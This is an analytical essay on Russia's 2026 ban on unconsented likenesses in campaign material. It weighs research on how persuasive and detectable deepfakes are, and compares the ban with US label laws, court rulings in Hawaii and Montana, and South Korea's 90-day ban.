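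The video shows a real person doing something he never did, but it is a poor example of the danger because hardly anyone would believe that a hippopotamus had been to a Russian polling station. It does illustrate the ban's limits, since the CEC could show West freely because its video was not campaign material. A picture of him on a party's leaflet would be unlawful, and his written consent would make it lawful only if he were a Russian citizen.

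Pamfilova's other example came from St Petersburg. Vesti reported her as saying that the city's election commission had made a joke deepfake of its chairman, Maxim Meiksin, to show how someone could manipulate voters. The video shows several versions of him, in different guises, in a polling station. Meiksin had said that he liked it but denied any part in making it, according to Piter TV's *В Петербурге создали дипфейк с Максимом Мейксиным для демонстрации рисков ИИ* (2026). Both accounts could be true if his staff made the video without him.

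Piter TV also reports that the St Petersburg commission had not encountered any real deepfakes during the campaign. This is one of the few concrete statements from an election commission on the subject. St Petersburg, Russia's second-largest city, was electing its own parliament as well as Duma deputies. Pamfilova may have had other regions in mind, but she named none in these reports.

She said there were 22 criminal cases connected with the election. RT reported this figure alongside her remarks on deepfakes but did not say that any of the cases involved one.

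The fakes that news sites reported in circulation appear to have been simpler. On 18 September Vesti ran a headline about a fake online appeal telling people to come to a military enlistment office for the election. In wartime, such an appeal could scare men of fighting age away from voting. The day before, the CEC had warned of fake letters demanding that officials stop preparing for the vote, according to a Vedomosti headline. Neither headline mentions AI, and a forger could write either text without it. The likeness ban would not have applied to them unless someone had turned the appeal into campaign material with a person's face or voice.

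### Genuine footage and the charge of fakery

If voters learn that AI can fake any video from a polling station, officials can dismiss a real one as fake. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". It matters a lot in Russia, where observers and voters have long relied on video to document ballot stuffing.

The official warnings gave some grounds for this worry. On the eve of the vote, Parlamentskaya Gazeta wrote that the main new tactic of those trying to disrupt it would be deepfakes of voting violations. A reader who believed this had a reason to doubt any video of a violation before seeing it. Budarina's speech had also presented deepfakes and complaints about "non-existent violations" as two parts of the same attack on the commissions.

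The warning about live broadcasts casts doubt on the official cameras too. If a party saved a broadcast of an official stuffing a ballot box, the commission could respond that hackers had altered the picture. Someone could also hide real stuffing by replacing the footage with a picture of an empty room, and the people who run the video system could do this without hacking it. There is no evidence that anyone did either in 2026.

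Other evidence can often show whether a video of ballot stuffing is real. If ballots were stuffed, the box should contain more ballots than there are signatures on the voter list, unless someone forged signatures too. Other people in the room may have seen or filmed the same thing, and the original file from a phone or camera is harder to fake than a compressed copy on Telegram. But the election commissions hold most of these records, including the voter lists and stored video, and they would often be judging an accusation against their own staff.

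Pamfilova did not dismiss every report of a violation. On the day she showed the Kanye West video, Life.ru reported her promise that those responsible for an incident with ballots in the Komi republic would be "harshly punished". No report of her statements on 17 and 19 September describes her rejecting a particular recording as AI-made. But the CEC does not appear to have published a list of the deepfakes it says it recorded, so outsiders cannot check whether any were genuine recordings.

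## Whether the ban's design suits its aim of protecting voters

The Duma does not seem to have published a detailed argument for the ban, but its reported aims of curbing deepfakes and making campaigns more transparent suggest one along these lines:

1. Synthetic likenesses can mislead voters.
2. Voters and officials cannot reliably detect them.
3. A rule based on consent is easier to apply than one based on deception.

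Conclusion: election law should bar any likeness or voice that the person concerned has not authorised.

Suppose that a week before the vote, a party releases an AI-made clip of a rival candidate confessing to taking a bribe. Psychologists have run an experiment on a very similar case.

### Whether deepfakes mislead people

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. They made the video by filming one actor and swapping in another's face. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

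In the second experiment, with 275 participants, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 10.4% of the control group. An unaltered video of the confession convinced 89.7%, only slightly more than the deepfake.

These figures probably overstate what one clip could do in an election. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, who knew almost nothing else about Carter. A real candidate would deny the confession, and many voters would already have a view of him.

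Studies disagree about whether fake video is more dangerous than other kinds of falsehood. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made new deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as credible as the same falsehoods in text or audio. More than 40% of a representative American sample believed the made-up scandals, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The videos turned people against their targets about as much as ordinary attack advertisements did.

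Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, got a different result with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. The results of a smaller experiment with 443 people, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), fall between the two. Homemade deepfakes created false memories of scandals and in some cases cut voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text.

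The first premise therefore holds, though even a convincing fake can mislead only the voters who see it. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes in that campaign reached few people and came from little-known accounts. There seems to be no comparable research on Russian voters.

### Whether anyone can spot them

The second premise has become stronger as video generators have improved. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on five-second clips of people speaking. The volunteers identified 52.6% of the clips from seven recent generators as fake, compared with about 70% to 75% of the fakes in two other collections. They recognised 76% of the genuine clips as real.

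Volunteers in a study by Shykula and colleagues called 52.6% of fake clips fake, but only 24% of genuine ones, so they were not guessing. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, they would be right about 64% of the time, which makes the study's description of 52.6% as barely above chance a little too pessimistic. But one free model, which animates a still frame from a real video, fooled them almost completely. They called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as genuine footage. A forger with a photograph of a politician could do the same, and no company could refuse the request, because the model runs on the user's own computer.

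Automated detectors did badly too. On a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfectly separating real from fake, one detector fell from 94.3 on an older collection to 49.8 on the new clips. The best of the nine detectors scored 69.7. Retraining it on clips from a newer generator raised its score to at least 93 on three of the four commercial generators, but retraining it on clips from another model made it worse overall. An election commission would need to keep updating its detector and would not know in advance which fakes the detector would miss.

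Other studies give a mixed picture:

- In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people correctly judged 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both, so their confidence was a poor guide to when they had been fooled.
- In a Utah Valley University study, almost 60% of those who saw a deepfake said it was real, and viewers recognised real videos only half the time, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.
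- For still pictures of faces, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies and found that untrained people often performed near chance.

This evidence concerns judging a clip by looking at it, and the DF26 volunteers did not even have sound. Officials can do more, such as asking the party for the original file or asking the rival where he was that evening. The premise is convincing for a voter scrolling through Telegram or a commission with one day left, but less convincing for a commission with three weeks.

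### Consent or deception

An election commission can check consent more easily than deception, because it only has to identify the person in the clip and look for a signed form. To establish deception, it has to decide whether the event shown happened and whether viewers would believe that it did.

Hawaii tried the second approach. Its law covered realistic depictions of things a person had not said or done, if someone distributed them "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii found this unconstitutionally vague because speakers had to guess at the risk and officials could enforce the law according to their own biases.

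A dispute in Montana shows the same difficulty in a real case. A political committee sent out mailers with real photographs of candidates, edited to add pride flags and buttons, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. Two of the candidates said this broke the state's deepfake law. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* reported that lawyers for Dan Bartel, the committee's organiser, said the mailers were not fakes. Under Russia's ban, the mailers would be unlawful because the candidates had not agreed to appear, so a commission would not have to decide whether they were fakes.

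The third premise is therefore mostly right, at least for material that a party files. The consent rule has its own hard cases, such as crowds and monuments, but officials can usually apply it without deciding what is true.

Consent, however, protects the person shown rather than voters. The scholar T. Yu. Frolova, whom Ilinyh cites, treats fakes as a violation of a candidate's right to stand, because they distort what voters know about him. On that view, it makes sense to require the candidate's consent. But a party can also mislead voters with that consent. For example, it could make an avatar of a seriously ill candidate that gives vigorous speeches every day, and it would not have to label them.

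The conclusion also goes further than the premises support, because the first two premises concern synthetic likenesses, while the ban covers genuine ones as well. A defender could reply that if officials cannot tell the two apart, a rule against fakes alone would let every forger claim that his clip was real. That is a fair argument for covering a recording of a rival, but it does little to justify keeping a photograph of a Lenin statue out of a newspaper, as in Tyumen, because nobody there doubted that the statue existed.

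One defence of the ban on fictional people is that a deepfake of an invented person can influence what voters believe about a politician. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed British participants a deepfake of an invented witness, who said in a podcast that she had seen a politician drive away from a crash. The clip made them more likely to think the politician guilty, although he never appeared on screen. A law that protects only the likenesses of real candidates could miss such a clip. The Russian ban covers the invented witness, but it also covers fictional people who accuse nobody, such as an invented steelworker.

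### Objections to the ban

One of the main objections to laws of this kind, made by satirists, is that they restrict satire. The Babylon Bee, an American satirical site, challenged Hawaii's law together with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI-made pictures mocking the governor, including one of him with a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels". Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, found that only a fraction of political deepfakes are deceptive, so a ban on all of them restricts a lot of material that was never meant to fool anyone.

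In the ban's defense, satire misleads people too. Some readers have taken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news, as the Hawaii court noted. An exception for satire would also require officials to use a good deal of discretion in deciding what counts as a joke. The Russian rule avoids that by banning all jokes that use an opponent's face or voice without consent. That is a heavy restriction to impose for administrative convenience, especially when the joke is a crude cartoon.

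As worded, the law bans even truthful pictures. Some recordings are easy to verify, such as a speech that state television broadcast live. The usual defence of the ban would be that a commission cannot verify every recording, and that a party can still describe the event in words. Hawaii's law suggests a way to deal with edited footage. Anyone relying on its exemption for labelled fakes had to cite the original recording, so that viewers could compare the two.

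A consent rule restricts criticism more than praise. The Hawaii court expected a similar imbalance under its own state's law, since no candidate would sue over a clip that improved his chances. In Russia the imbalance is built into the procedure, because a rival can sign consent for a flattering picture and refuse it for an embarrassing one. Although the rule formally treats all parties alike, it probably favours those in office, who have a record to attack and whose faces appear on the news anyway.

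Critics could still make the same point in writing, as a defender of the ban might argue. They would lose little by switching if Barari and colleagues are right that text is as credible as video, but so would forgers, and the ban would then protect voters less than its supporters hope. If Dan is right that video has a special effect, the ban prevents more harm but also takes more away from honest critics.

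Russian Election Monitor and the analyst Konstantin Kalachev object to the burden the ban puts on parties with dead leaders. The ban is easier to defend against this objection for AI than for photographs. A digital Zhirinovsky can endorse a candidate he never met, and he is not alive to object, while an archive photograph attributes no new statements to him. The Duma could have banned new speech by the dead and allowed old pictures. That would have stopped the LDPR's chatbot from speaking in the campaign but still let the KPRF show its statue.

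The last objection is that the ban binds parties that identify themselves but misses anonymous campaigners, who will not fill in consent documents. Before the Duma passed the ban, Ilinyh warned of smear campaigns using fakes on platforms that Russia blocks but its citizens can still reach.

Restraining the parties still helps because they have the money and the audience to spread a fake widely. In the Canadian study, accounts with many followers shared few deepfakes. According to the same study, however, the danger comes from a small number of plausible fabrications timed for a tense moment, and a forger can produce one without a party's name on it.

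### Labels

By June 2026, more than 30 US states had passed laws on AI-made media that apply to political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. There was no equivalent federal law. The most common type of state law requires a label that viewers can see or hear. Colorado and Washington also require one in the file's metadata. Most of these states exempt satire and allow news broadcasters to show deepfakes in genuine reporting, often with a warning.

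Enforcement in US states is quite different from Russia's. In most states, the candidate shown in the deepfake can sue whoever paid for the advertisement. In Maryland only the state can act, and penalties elsewhere range from small fines to prison. Virginia's rule is closer to Russia's consent rule because it lets people sue over AI depictions they did not permit, but it does not cover ordinary photographs.

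A label lets voters see the material and judge it for themselves, but the evidence on whether they then discount it is rather discouraging. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people beforehand that the Carter video was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of it fell from 86.5% to 47.1%, still far above the control group's 10.4%. Of the 47 people who had seen a specific or general warning and accepted that the video was fake, 21 still relied on it to find him guilty.

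The experiment's design may partly explain this. Carter is fictional, so some participants may have accepted what the video showed as part of his story. But other studies have found the same general pattern. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment with 1,250 participants, a warning reduced the effect of the invented witness but did not remove it. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that fact-checks did not fully repair the harm, while Dan found them more effective.

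A general warning that deepfakes exist reduced belief in the fake confession to 62.5%, but it also reduced belief in the genuine one, from 89.7% to 82.1%. Ella Pamfilova's warnings during the September vote were of this kind.

American courts have instead objected that labels force people to say something. In August 2025 Judge John A. Mendez struck down a California law that let satirists post deepfakes if they labelled them. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported his finding that the law both censored and compelled speech.

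Senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored Montana's law, told KTVQ that it did not prohibit anything and "just requires disclosure". On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his committee, according to Lutey (2026), *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. She found the law likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Her order protects only Bartel and his committee for now.

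### Bans on realistic deception

Maryland and Texas go further than labels and ban realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters. Such a ban doesn't cover genuine recordings or obvious parodies, so in theory it fits the aim of protecting voters much better than the Russian rule does.

Hawaii's law shows how hard it is to draft such a ban. It covered only advertisements that a reasonable viewer would believe, applied from February of an election year until the general election, exempted most broadcasters and platforms, and let anyone avoid the ban by adding a prominent label. A court still struck it down on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply again.

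The judge accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections from deepfakes, but found that the state had not shown that rebuttals, media education and its existing laws on defamation and election fraud would fail. The judge also found the law too broad, since it covered changes made with any "digital technology" and could apply to a private message between two people.

In an alert, Wiley Rein says that the California and Hawaii laws fell because they lacked exemptions for satire. The Hawaii court also had other grounds, so an exemption might not have saved that law. The court's reliance on rebuttals also seems optimistic when a clip appears the night before a vote. The state's expert told the court that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The opposing expert replied that written lies do too, which is true but gives little reason to rely on rebuttals.

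These rulings apply the US constitution and have no force in Russia, but their criticisms would apply even more strongly to the Russian ban. Its term "information technologies" is as broad as "digital technology", and it has no exemption for satire or labelled material.

### South Korea's ninety days

South Korea bans realistic AI-made campaign material for the 90 days before a vote. Outside that period, campaigns may use it if they label it clearly, according to *Deepfakes, real votes*. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March.

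A ban may cover a fixed period because corrections take time. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* provides some support for this reasoning. In a follow-up with 300 people, the invented scandals had no lasting effect on beliefs or memories after participants received a thorough explanation that they were false. A politician smeared in January has months to give voters such an explanation, but one smeared on the eve of the vote does not. Russia's ban is also temporary, because campaign material exists only during a campaign, but it does not become stricter as the vote approaches.

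South Korea's ban on deepfake election campaigning, which the National Assembly passed in December 2023, carries heavy penalties. At the time, Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* gave the maximum penalty as seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos* gives five years in prison or a fine of 30 million won for manipulating videos to help or defeat a candidate, which may be a separate offence.

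Enforcement has been much lighter. More than 10,000 illegal AI-made items circulated during South Korea's 2025 presidential election (Ahn, 2026, *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*). That December, the election commission announced that it had fined two people 5 million won (about $3,400) each, which MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) calls the first enforcement case under the rules. The commission may have had many other items removed without fining anyone, but the risk of punishment for any one item looks small.

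Officials there face the same obstacles as Russia's. People share fakes in closed online groups, and it can be hard to say whom a picture shows. In May 2026 an image of a man seen from behind in a party jacket, carrying shopping through a market, caused a dispute because he resembled the candidate Cho Kuk. The interior ministry built a detection model for the June elections, but the DF26 results suggest it will need frequent retraining.

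### The fake confession under four rules

The table below applies the four designs to the clip of the rival confessing, a genuine recording of the same confession and an obvious parody. In each case, a party openly publishes the item during a campaign without the rival's consent.

| Rule | Fake confession | Genuine recording | Obvious parody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's ban | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
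| Label law | Lawful with a label | Lawful | Usually lawful without a label |
| Ban on realistic deception | Unlawful, though Hawaii accepted a label | Lawful | Lawful |
| South Korea's rule | Unlawful in the last 90 days, lawful with a label before that | Lawful | Depends on how realistic it looks |

A label is the weakest remedy for the fake confession. The rival could still sue for defamation, but if voters behaved like the participants in the Carter experiment, many who saw the label would think him guilty anyway. The Russian and South Korean rules remove the clip, though Russia's older provision on deceptive recordings already covered it. The new ban lets the commission act faster, because it does not have to establish that the rival never confessed.

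That is an advantage a week before a vote. Under the other three rules, the rival says the clip is fake, the party says it is genuine, and someone has to decide who is right. A mistake in either direction can hurt voters. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled the genuine confession a deepfake, the share of participants who found Carter guilty because of the confession fell from 89.7% to 65.8%.

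Russia's design serves voters worst when the recording is genuine. If the candidate really did confess, voters have good reason to want to hear the recording, and the Russian rule is the only one that lets him keep it out of his opponents' campaign. A news outlet could still broadcast it, though few independent outlets still operate inside Russia.

If the clip comes from an anonymous channel, none of the four rules protects voters much. Hawaii's law applied to anyone who distributed a deceptive advertisement, which was one reason the court found it too broad. A California law required platforms to remove political deepfakes that users reported, but Judge Mendez struck that down too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

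For material that parties publish openly, Russia could have kept most of the ban's speed while blocking fewer genuine recordings. The Duma could have required parties to file the original of any recording of a rival along with the usual copy, and banned only recordings whose original a party could not produce. A party could then broadcast a genuine recording of a rival's confession, and a forger would have to fake the original as well.
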